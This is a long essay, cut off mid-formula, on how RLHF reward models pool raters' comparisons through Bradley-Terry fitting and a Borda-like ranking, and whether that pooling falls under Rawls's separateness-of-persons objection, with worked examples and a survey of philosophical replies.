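# The separateness-of-persons objection to pooling raters' judgments in reward models

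## How comparisons from many raters become one reward score

Companies that build large language models teach them how to behave partly by paying raters (also called annotators or labelers) to say which of two answers is better. The company uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Raters often disagree, but the usual reward model is pooled, meaning that the company fits a single score to everyone's comparisons at once, without taking into account who made each one.

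John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A pooled reward score seems open to a similar objection, because it lets one rater's judgment cancel another's. Whether it really is depends on how the score is produced.

### From comparisons to a score

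The full method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36 pairs) and fitted a reward model to the pairs. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and an optimisation algorithm made higher-scoring answers more likely.

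A comparison usually records only which of two responses a rater preferred, not how strongly. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents on six families of models, notes that Anthropic's early raters did report the strength of their preferences. Anthropic's researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". For Llama 2, Meta had raters choose among four grades of preference and trained the reward model to push the two responses' scores further apart for stronger grades.

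To get from such records to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. The gap r(a) − r(b) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer the first response.

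The probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI had to pick one, and it shifted the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. This warning matters for the comparison with utilitarianism because a reward score predicts choices and does not come from measuring anyone's well-being.

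The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the copy's internal weights to maximise the likelihood. For each recorded comparison, the formula uses the current scores to calculate the probability that the response the rater chose would win. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities across the whole dataset, so the best weights are the ones that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In practice the computer adds logarithms, because a product of many thousands of fractions is too small to handle. This method is a form of logistic regression on differences in score.

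Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite result. A choice the model predicted with 95% confidence therefore barely moves the scores, while a choice to which it gave 5% moves them a lot.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help American high school students with college admissions, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students, but most customers would rather read about something else. Suppose that 100 customers compare answer a, which leaves the grant out, with answer b, which includes it, and that 70 prefer a. If p is the probability the model gives to a being preferred,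 the 70 comparisons favouring a widen the gap between the two answers' scores with a combined strength of 70 × (1 − p), and the other 30 narrow it with a combined strength of 30 × p. The two balance when p is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 in favour of a.

### From the score to the model's behaviour

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a set of probabilities over responses to each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the standard objective, which is to maximize the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only reliable on responses like those that raters saw,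 and because without it the policy may collapse into giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The exact solution to the objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows what β does. Suppose the admissions chatbot started out equally likely to give answer a or answer b. With β at 1, the score gap of 0.85 makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of a, the same as the split among the customers. With β at 0.1, the odds are more than 4,700 to 1. The 30 customers who wanted to hear about the grant still narrow the gap in scores, but they can have almost no effect on what the chatbot writes. The size of that effect depends on β, which engineers choose to keep training stable.

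### Where the rater's identity drops out

Rafailov and colleagues describe the dataset used to fit the reward model as a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, the response that won, and the response that lost. The triples don't record who made the choice. A company may well keep that information somewhere, but the reward model never receives it, and no later step can recover it from the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice and is not an input to the reward model.

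The Bradley-Terry formula makes the omission look harmless because it is read as assuming that a single true scoring function lies behind all the choices. Every rater is assumed to follow that function with some noise, making more errors when two responses are close. Under this assumption, the 30 votes for answer b are errors, and there is nothing to omit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a related problem from earlier in the method's history: reinforcement learning developed around clearly defined goals, and the notion of reward inherited from that work fits badly when developers reduce many people's desires to one function.

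Two different situations can produce the same data. In one, 100 people each have a settled view, and 70 of them favour a. In the other, a single rater answers the same question on 100 different days and picks a on 70 of them. Either way, the company ends up with 70 triples in which a won and 30 in which b won, so the fitted scores are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues generalise this by writing the chance that a beats b as an average over the hidden context. The data can reveal only that average, which many different populations share.

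But the two cases call for different responses. If one wavering rater picks *a* on most days, then choosing *a* is a decent guess at what she really thinks, and no one else loses out. Choosing *a* for the crowd means that 30 people lose out.

Real data probably mix firm disagreement with inconsistent answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded comparisons express no real opinion. In two datasets, they find that raters' inconsistency leans in particular directions, whereas the standard picture assumes it scatters evenly. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a 70-30 split does not prove that 30 people hold a firm contrary view, since some of them might have answered differently a week later. Finding out requires recording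 who answered and asking the same people again, but the pooled fit uses neither raters' identities nor their repeat answers.

In practice, even the split between raters is hard to see. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) lists a separate step in the usual pipeline where developers combine several raters' verdicts on the same output, for instance by majority vote. To save money, InstructGPT's developers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually nothing to combine. Fitting the reward model pooled the judgments instead. A reward model has one set of weights for all prompts, so two raters with opposed tastes pull those weights in opposite directions even if they never saw the same prompt. Although nobody holds a vote, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the resulting scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count, a voting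 rule, would.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It uses the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, in place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. It maximises the same likelihood over the same anonymous triples, so it pools raters in the same way.

### Who the raters are

Raters are mostly paid workers following written instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, gave them detailed guidelines, and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They were mostly English speakers living in Southeast Asia or the United States, and Chalkidis reports that three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States. Chalkidis could report much less about later models because their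 documentation includes little about who did the rating. The documentation for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen has no information about how the companies hired or prepared their raters.

OpenAI chose its contractors partly by testing how often they agreed with its own researchers. Those who passed still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, when choosing at random between two responses would give 50%. A second group, hired without the test, agreed slightly more often, at 77%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the left-out contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. Within this small workforce, a pooled score therefore carried over quite well to people who had no part in it, but this is less reassuring about people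 unlike them.

Some projects recruit raters more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour. It instructed them to judge responses by their own opinions, whereas raters in preference collection often apply someone else's rubric.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, and in the variant called constitutional AI, it does so by applying written principles that people have chosen. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company aimed the model's later training at the values in a written constitution and still engages paid workers for "preference selection". *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts assess quality, treats comparisons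 and written rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback where a computer cannot simply check the answer.

In the admissions example, the raters were the chatbot's own users, and the students whose preference was outvoted went without the information about aid. The contractors who trained InstructGPT, by contrast, wrote only some of the prompts themselves. Most came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect. They also doubt that the average rater is always the right target. They suggest that developers may want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group. A reward model fitted without regard to who the raters are cannot do this. A contractor whose comparison goes against the majority may never use the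 model, while the result affects people who share her preference but rated nothing.

When two raters disagree, then, what does pooling do to the one who loses?

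## What the separateness-of-persons objection claims

Rawls objected to a theory that lets some people lose whenever others gain more. Philosophers have repeated the objection for half a century without always meaning the same thing, and Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, complains that critics often make it but rarely explain it. Its versions, of which there are at least four, need separate treatment because a reply that defeats one can fail against another, and a method of combining raters' judgments might be open to only one of them.

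### From one life to a whole society

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues against classical utilitarianism, which holds that a society is just when its institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction, summed over all its members. He begins with the reasoning that makes this view attractive. A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as long as nobody else is affected. Her well-being consists of her satisfactions at different moments, and she is free to trade some for others. If a society's well-being consists in the same way of its members' satisfactions, then it seems that the society may accept a loss to one member for a larger gain to another.

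In a footnote, Rawls quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart taking this step bluntly. A sensible person endures a painful trip to the dentist to avoid toothache. Smart asks why it would be less sensible to inflict similar pain on Jones if that were the only way to spare Robinson a pain as bad as the toothache.

No single person feels both Jones's pain and Robinson's relief, so the argument needs someone to weigh one against the other. Rawls assigns this role to the impartial spectator, an imagined observer found in David Hume and Adam Smith, who knows all the relevant facts, has nothing at stake and sympathises perfectly with everyone. The spectator imagines himself in each person's situation in turn and feels that person's desires as if they were his own. The pains he imagines offset the pleasures, so once he has considered everyone, the strength of his approval matches the net total. He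 then has one large set of desires and limited means of satisfying it, much like a shopper deciding how to spend a budget.

Rawls objects that this procedure works only by "conflating all persons into one". The procedure also explains why classical utilitarians care only indirectly about how satisfaction is spread among people, just as they care only indirectly about how one person spreads her satisfactions over her life. Rawls agrees that moral judgments should be impartial, but he thinks utilitarians have mistaken impersonality for impartiality. He would define impartiality from the standpoint of the people in dispute, who must settle on principles for judging their claims before any of them knows which position will be hers.

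Rawls supports this with a thought experiment from Thomas Nagel. A benevolent person knows he is about to split into all the members of a society, each with separate experiences and memories, and has to choose principles for them. Rawls admits that it is unclear which principles he would choose, but thinks that maximising the total would no longer be the natural choice. He concludes that maximising the total had looked attractive only because the spectator made many lives resemble one.

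### Conflation

On the conflation reading, the utilitarian's mistake is to extend one person's way of choosing to a whole society. Rawls distrusts this step because he holds that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is, and a society consists of distinct people with separate aims.

But this argument criticises only one route to utilitarianism. Rawls calls it the most natural route but concedes that there are others. He also has some difficulty finding utilitarians who took it. The most explicit statement of it he knows comes from C. I. Lewis, whose theory of right was not utilitarian, and he finds only hints of it in Henry Sidgwick, whom he treats as the best representative of the classical view.

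R. M. Hare took a different route and defended it against the philosopher J. L. Mackie in *Utility and Rights* (1984), edited by R. G. Frey. Hare argues that to be concerned for someone is to seek her good, so to be equally concerned for everyone is to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. He thinks this is exactly what utilitarianism requires. The argument doesn't treat people as parts of a larger person. Mackie had said that Hare's method amalgamates everyone's point of view, but Hare rejected that word. His moral thinker considers each person's situation separately and then asks how to be fair to all of them, as a judge does after hearing both sides.

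Hare's reply answers the charge that utilitarians forget that people are distinct, but his comparison with a judge helps him less. A judge who has heard both sides usually decides by asking who has the better claim, not who wants more to win. Hare needs a further argument to show that equal concern requires adding up interests, and people who reject utilitarianism will not grant that it does.

Mackie also questioned the starting point, that a prudent person adds up the gains and losses in her own life. Someone might refuse to let any long stretch of her life be too miserable, however great the joys at other times. Hare answered that such a person gives the misery more negative value than she gives the joys positive value, so by her own estimate the joys don't make up for it. This reply preserves the idea that she adds up gains and losses, but it does so by letting her values be whatever makes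 the sum agree with her choice.

Norcross divides the separateness charge into two objections. The first denies that the gains and losses of different people can combine to make one outcome better than another. He finds this untenable, and it does have some strange implications. John Taurek, who rejected such combining, held that there is no moral reason to prefer one death to five. The second objection accepts that outcomes can be better or worse overall, but denies that this settles what anyone ought to do. According to Norcross, this objection depends on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, that almost all consequentialists (people who judge acts by their consequences alone) reject. This leaves a stand-off, because consequentialists don't show that a distinction is empty by rejecting it.

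Judging by consequences doesn't require adding up goods across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, and points out that a consequentialist could add up the goods within each person's life but not across lives.

The conflation reading therefore undermines one argument for utilitarianism but doesn't refute utilitarianism itself. Anyone who defends adding gains and losses across people because a sensible person adds them across her own life needs a further reason, and Hare at least tried to give one.

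### Compensation

The dentist's patient suffers and is later spared toothache, but if someone hurts Jones to spare Robinson, Jones gets nothing in return. Robert Nozick made this the centre of the objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that a person used in this way "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and that this is the only life the person has. Talk of a net benefit to society obscures the point, because society is not a further being that suffers Jones's pain and then enjoys Robinson's relief.

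David Brink replies, in the *Oxford Handbook of Consequentialism* (2020), that hardly anyone can accept the principle this argument seems to need, which is that imposing a loss without compensation is always wrong. Rawls's own theory would conflict with it. Rawls allows economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular, and bringing an existing society into line with that rule would often impose uncompensated losses on wealthy people. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar point about any tax on high incomes that funds help for people in need.

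Nozick could accept this result because he opposed redistributive taxation, but most people who cite the separateness of persons cannot. They also need to explain what counts as a loss. When two people want incompatible things, either decision leaves one of them with less than she might have had, and the other's gain won't compensate her. A ban on uncompensated losses would then rule out both options, unless some baseline determines which person is really giving something up. Nozick has a baseline because he thinks people start with rights over themselves and what they own. Without a similar baseline, the compensation reading can't settle an ordinary conflict of interests.

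Some utilitarians argue that the loser is compensated in advance. In John Harsanyi's defence of summing, people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so summing gives each of them a better prospect, although the loser is still not compensated afterwards.

Brink's reply defeats the simple ban but doesn't refute Nozick's observation. Robinson's relief may justify what happens to Jones, but it doesn't benefit Jones. He can still ask why he in particular should bear the burden, and telling him that the total went up answers his question only if he already accepts that totals are what matter.

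### Fungibility

A total can stay the same when one person replaces another. Frey, in his introduction to the collection, applies this to killing. If killing is wrong because it reduces the amount of pleasure in the world, then someone who killed one person and created another with an equally pleasant life would have made up for the loss. On this view, people seem to matter only as interchangeable receptacles for pleasure. Frey says this causes unease about utilitarianism, but he leaves open whether the unease is justified.

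Richard Yetter Chappell's answer, in "Value Receptacles" (2015), starts with a case that seems to support the charge. Connie has enough antidote to save one of two people who have swallowed poison. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a serious moral mistake, but he denies that utilitarianism commits her to it. A utilitarian can treat each person's welfare as a separate good, to be wanted for that person's sake. Connie should then feel torn and regret the death of the person she doesn't save. The two goods are commensurable, since she can weigh one against the other, but they are not fungible, since neither replaces the other without loss. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing the one.

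In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) turns the charge against those who make it. He argues that if separate people have independent value, then, other things being equal, it should be five times worse for five people to be tortured to death than for one. On his view, someone who denies this fails to give each of the five their due.

The answer succeeds for attitudes, but it doesn't affect which option wins. Whenever the totals differ, Connie will save the same people whether she feels torn or indifferent. The difference in attitude is still real for a human rescuer. But a voting rule or a formula has no attitudes, so any difference between outweighing a loss and erasing it would have to appear somewhere else, such as in a record of who lost and how much.

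Christine Korsgaard makes a stronger claim, which Chappell's answer doesn't address. She argues that what is good for me plus what is good for you may not be good for anyone. If all value is value for somebody, then the total across two lives is not value for anyone, and it is hard to say in what sense a larger total is better.

One way to respond is to show that numbers can matter without any total. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, defines two conditions that make this possible. Impartiality holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which people occupy which positions. The Pareto condition holds that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose a rescuer can save either Carol or both Anna and Ben:

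1. Saving only Anna would be exactly as good as saving only Carol, by impartiality.
2. Saving Anna and Ben is better than saving only Anna, by the Pareto condition, because Ben gains and no one loses.
3. So saving Anna and Ben is better than saving only Carol.

The argument never adds Anna's good to Ben's, but some philosophers still reject it. Hirose suggests that Jens Timmermann and Weyma Lübbe do so out of concern for the separateness of persons. Their concern is understandable, since a world in which Anna survives instead of Carol is worse for Carol. But accepting Carol's complaint would mean giving up impartiality, and Anna could make the same complaint if Carol survived instead.

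### Justifiability to each person

Anna, Ben and Carol all stand to lose the same thing, so the argument about them doesn't settle cases where many small gains compete with one large loss. The justifiability reading is strongest in these cases. Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, a Japanese article on Rawls's phrase, thinks Rawls intended this reading all along. On Ikeda's reading, Rawls was mainly accusing utilitarians of neglecting each person's right to ask for a justification that makes sense from her own point of view, rather than of supporting unfair policies.

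Nagel turned this idea into a procedure. When interests conflict, no result can be fully acceptable to everyone, but one can consider each result from each person's point of view and choose the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". Followed strictly, this procedure gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, no matter how many others would benefit from a different choice.

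T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the idea its most developed form. Under his version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it is disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. His best-known example is the Transmitter Room. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. If enough people are watching, a utilitarian has to leave him there. Scanlon avoids this conclusion by requiring that every objection to a principle come from an individual. Jones can object to an hour of severe pain, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, because no one suffers the combined disappointment of all the viewers.

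Scanlon allows two exceptions to the rule. The number of people affected can break a tie between equal burdens, and it can also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. A viewer's disappointment is much smaller than Jones's pain, so neither exception applies.

Derek Parfit admired Scanlon's theory but thought this part of it was a mistake. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, he argues that utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, and that there is nothing wrong with counting people. He illustrates this with two medical cases in which Jack and several others, all aged 25, have conditions that will shorten their lives.

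| | If no one is treated | If the doctors treat Jack alone | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack dies at 30, the others at 70 | Jack lives to 70, the others also to 70 | Jack dies at 30, the others live to 75 |
| Case Two | Everyone dies at 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others die at 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

In both cases, Jack stands to gain 40 years and each of the others 5. Scanlon's rule favours Jack both times, however many others there are. Parfit finds this fairly plausible in Case One, at least when there are no more than about twenty others. In Case Two he thinks it is clearly false, since it would give Jack 40 years and let a million people die at 30 when all of them could have lived to 35. The difference between the cases is that Jack is much worse off than the others only in Case One.

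Parfit therefore proposes that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, and that the number of people who would benefit also matters. His view differs from utilitarianism because he would choose the alternative in Case Two even if only six others benefited, when the doctors would add 35 years of life in total but could have added 40. In *Responses* (2017), he makes the related argument that a thousand people could reasonably reject a principle requiring doctors to give one other person 20 more years instead of giving each of the thousand 5 more years.

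Priority for the worse off could also explain the Transmitter Room. Jones is in severe pain and the viewers are comfortable, so his claim is stronger than theirs. But enough viewers can outweigh any finite extra weight given to Jones, and many people feel that no number of viewers would be enough. A defender of summing can reply that people are bad at intuitively distinguishing a million from a billion. That may be true, but while it gives us a reason to distrust the intuition, it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

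The priority view has also faced a separateness objection. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that it misses a moral difference between choices that affect one person and choices that affect several, because it gives the same extra weight to being badly off in both cases. Parfit (2012) replies at length in *Another Defence of the Priority View*.

Parfit's other argument against Scanlon concerns very small benefits. It targets the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. If a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each member, following the principle every time would give everyone one more year, whereas choosing the minutes every time would give everyone a little over a million minutes, or about two years. The principle would therefore leave everyone about a year worse off.

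*Aggregating the Right Moments* (2017), a blog post by Chappell, assumes that the million choices are independent in order to argue that this shows the principle is wrong even when the choice comes up only once. If handing out the minutes is worth the same each time, and doing it a million times is better than handing out a million years, then doing it once must be better too.

The inference is valid if all that matters is how much good each choice does. But the repeated case differs from the single one if compensation also matters. Over a million rounds, each person gives up one year and gets back about two, so everyone has a personal reason to prefer the minutes. In a single round, one person loses a year and gets nothing, and the gains go to strangers who would hardly notice them. Parfit would answer that a fundamental moral principle shouldn't change with the number of rounds. A contractualist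 can reply that the principle is still to act in ways that can be justified to each person, and that repetition changes what can be justified to her.

So the justifiability reading is still defensible, though in a weaker form than Scanlon gave it. Case Two makes it very hard to maintain that numbers never count, but it remains plausible that a person who faces a severe loss can demand a justification beyond the size of the total.

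### Four questions for any method of combining judgments

Hirose argues that none of the interpretations of separateness gives us reason to reject aggregation. Bastian Steuwer's thesis *One by One* defends the idea that separateness reveals something fundamental about morality. The dispute depends partly on how broadly "aggregation" is defined. For two people, one of Hirose's example formulas takes half the sum of their well-being and subtracts a quarter of the gap between them. If one person has 10 and the other has 2, the result is 6 − 2 = 4. If both have 5, the result is 5, so the equal outcome ranks higher even though its total is 10 instead of 12. This formula combines everyone's well-being into a single number but still takes distribution into account, so an objection to simple addition doesn't necessarily apply to every formula that produces one score.

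The philosophers in this debate were writing about pain, money and years of life. A rater comparing two answers may have nothing like that at stake, so "losing" here means only that the result goes against her judgment.

On the conflation reading, the objection applies when the case for a method depends on treating many people as one. One can test for this by imagining that all the judgments came from a single person on different days. If the defence offered for the method makes sense for her and gives no further reason for using it with many people, it relies on the step that Rawls attacked, though the method might still have a better defence.

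The question is whether the person who loses gets anything back and, if not, why she should be the one to lose. Given Nozick's point about compensation, the answer depends on many decisions taken together. People who take turns losing under a method, and all come out ahead, resemble Parfit's community choosing the minutes, while people who lose every time are closer to Jones in Smart's example.

One test for fungibility is whether the result still distinguishes a loss that others' gains outweighed from no loss at all. Ignoring people's names is acceptable in itself, and Hirose's impartiality condition requires it. A secret ballot ignores names, but a published count of 70 to 30 still shows that 30 voters lost. Publishing only the winner's name would hide whether anyone lost.

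On the justifiability reading, the test is whether someone could defend the result to the person with the strongest objection to it. The defence must compare her objection with those other individuals would have to the alternatives. In light of Parfit's cases, it may also cite how badly off each of them would be and how many others are in the same position, but it can't cite only the total.

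## What pooling does arithmetically to disagreement

In Smart's example, Robinson's relief can justify Jones's pain only if it is large enough relative to what Jones suffers. A pooled reward model also weighs people's judgments against each other, but it learns from comparisons that show which response a rater prefers and not by how much. Its rankings can therefore differ sharply from those of a utilitarian sum.

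### One comparison for one comparison

Take two responses to the same prompt, a and b, and let p be the share of comparisons that favour a. As with the 70-30 split among the chatbot's customers, the fitted model gives a exactly that chance of winning, so the gap in scores is

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split produces no gap between the two responses' scores, a 60-40 split produces a gap of 0.41, and an 80-20 split produces a gap of 1.39. The response with more comparisons in its favour scores higher, so each comparison cancels one contrary comparison in deciding the order, no matter who made either of them or what the choice meant to her. The size of the gap depends only on the ratio, so 8 comparisons against 2 produce the same gap as 8,000 against 2,000.

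This is a count of comparisons rather than people, so a contractor who submits 1,000 comparisons affects the scores ten times as often as one who submits 100. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers already assign people weights implicitly when they decide who enters the labelling pool. In the examples below, every rater submits the same number of comparisons, so counting comparisons is equivalent to counting people.

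### The grant example with stakes attached

In the admissions example, Siththaranjan and colleagues suppose that leaving out the Pell Grant makes things marginally better for most students and drastically worse for low-income ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 raters gain 10 units of utility (how much an answer is worth to a rater) when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 80 lose 1 because they have to read something irrelevant. The gains total 200 and the losses 80, so mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, and a utilitarian would mention it.

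The pooled score is instead lower for the answer with the grant. If each rater always reports her true preference, raters choose that answer in 20% of comparisons, so it scores ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the answer without the grant.

Real raters are less consistent, so suppose each one answers according to her own Bradley-Terry formula, with her utilities in place of the scores. Someone who gains 10 almost always picks the grant answer, with odds of about 22,000 to 1. Someone who loses 1 still picks it 27% of the time. Raters in the majority then pick the grant in about 22 of their 80 comparisons, which brings the total to roughly 42 out of 100 and the gap to about −0.34.

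The majority's inconsistency helps the minority here, because people with mild preferences contradict themselves more often. If the majority lost only 0.5 instead of 1, the two answers would score almost the same. But strengthening the minority's preference has almost no effect. If the 20 students gained 1,000 each instead of 10, average utility would rise by 199.2 instead of 1.2, but the gap would still be −0.34. The 20 already pick the grant answer almost every time, so no gain to them, however large, could make it score higher than the other answer.

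Consistency is also a poor measure of what someone has at stake. A rater may object to American spelling every time and lose nothing when a response uses it. The figure of +1.2 depends on a unit of utility meaning the same for every rater, an assumption the pooled score does not need.

### Three or more responses

With two responses, the pooled score follows the majority. With more, it follows the Borda count, which in this setting is a response's average probability of beating each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response whatever score fits best.

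*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces its central identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, no change to a single response's score can improve the likelihood, so each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score along the same curve for every response, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

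The Borda count can depart from both the majority and the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three responses, which have the following utilities for three groups of raters:

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

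Response a has the highest average and beats each of the others 60 to 40, but response b gets the top score because it beats c 90 to 10.

Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which tends to help compromises and hurt polarising responses. Here it picks b, which leaves everyone with something, over a, which leaves 40% of raters with nothing. Anyone who wants decisions to be justifiable to each person may welcome that result, but it follows from the rankings alone. Suppose that a and b were both disastrous for the last 10% of raters, with b very slightly less so. Those raters would rank the three responses as before, and b would still win, even though c harms nobody.

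The result also depends on things that have little to do with what raters want. If the developer happened to sample three paraphrases of a instead of one, and raters were indifferent between them, a would overtake b, with an average win rate of 55% to b's 52.5%. This sensitivity to near-duplicates is a known weakness of the Borda count, and language models often produce near-duplicates. The 60% who love a could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's average win rate to 35%.

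Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model get another rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the number of majority contests each response wins, which would rank response a first. The vote also treats a 51-49 split the same as a unanimous vote, so the reward model has no record of the people who disagreed.

In a real reward model, unlike the ideal one discussed so far, shared weights tie the scores of different responses together. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that when the score is a linear function of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality, which here means that a response everyone prefers should score higher. Fitting maximizes the likelihood of all the comparisons together, so it may reverse a unanimous pair if that improves the fit on pairs that affect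 the overall likelihood more. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Still, pooled fitting doesn't guarantee the Pareto condition, on which Hirose's argument for saving the greater number relied.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains the grant example. A response's percentile for a given rater is the percentage of all responses that she ranks below it. If raters report their preferences accurately, the average of these percentiles across raters equals the Borda count. Average utility is computed the same way, but with utilities in place of percentiles.

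A rater's favourite response ranks first whether it is slightly better than the next one or makes the difference between going to college and not going. If her utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles change quickly in the middle of the range and slowly at the ends, so a given difference in utility counts for more between two middling responses than between two extreme ones.

A percentile can't go above 100, however fanatical the rater is. This limit can be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Average utility gives the most influence to those with the most at stake, but if a developer had to rely on raters' own reports of their stakes, it would also give influence to those who exaggerated.

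The pooled score does rank responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. Departures caused by random moods and slips of attention might meet these conditions. The grant example doesn't, because raters' utilities vary far more for the answer that mentions the grant than for one that doesn't.

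Outside such conditions, no cleverer way of processing the same comparisons is certain to find the average. The proof needs only two responses and two populations, each split into equal halves:

1. In the first population, half the raters value b at 3 more than a, and half value it at 1 less. On average, b is better by 1.
2. In the second, half value b at 1 more than a, and half value it at 3 less. On average, b is worse by 1.
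3. If raters report their preferences accurately, both populations produce a 50-50 split, however many comparisons the developer collects.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data must give identical scores, so it gets at least one of the populations wrong.

Halpern and colleagues show that the problem persists even when raters answer inconsistently, unless the chance of preferring a response rises in a straight line with the difference in utility, which it doesn't in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the grant example, the 20 students who gain 10 and the 80 who lose 1 together produce a gap of −0.34, but so would 100 identical raters who each find the grant answer worse by 0.34. A reward model fitted to either population would give the same scores, even though mentioning the grant does a great deal of good in the first and mildly annoys everyone in the second.

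Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such scores describe a "mythical user", the one person whose tastes would best explain everyone's comparisons. This is very close to what Rawls meant by conflating persons. But the mythical user in the grant example slightly dislikes financial aid information, whereas someone who felt what all 100 raters feel would want the chatbot to provide it.

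### What training does to a minority

How strongly training acts on the score gap depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If two responses start out equally likely, the odds in favour of the first become exp(gap/β), which works out as

odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

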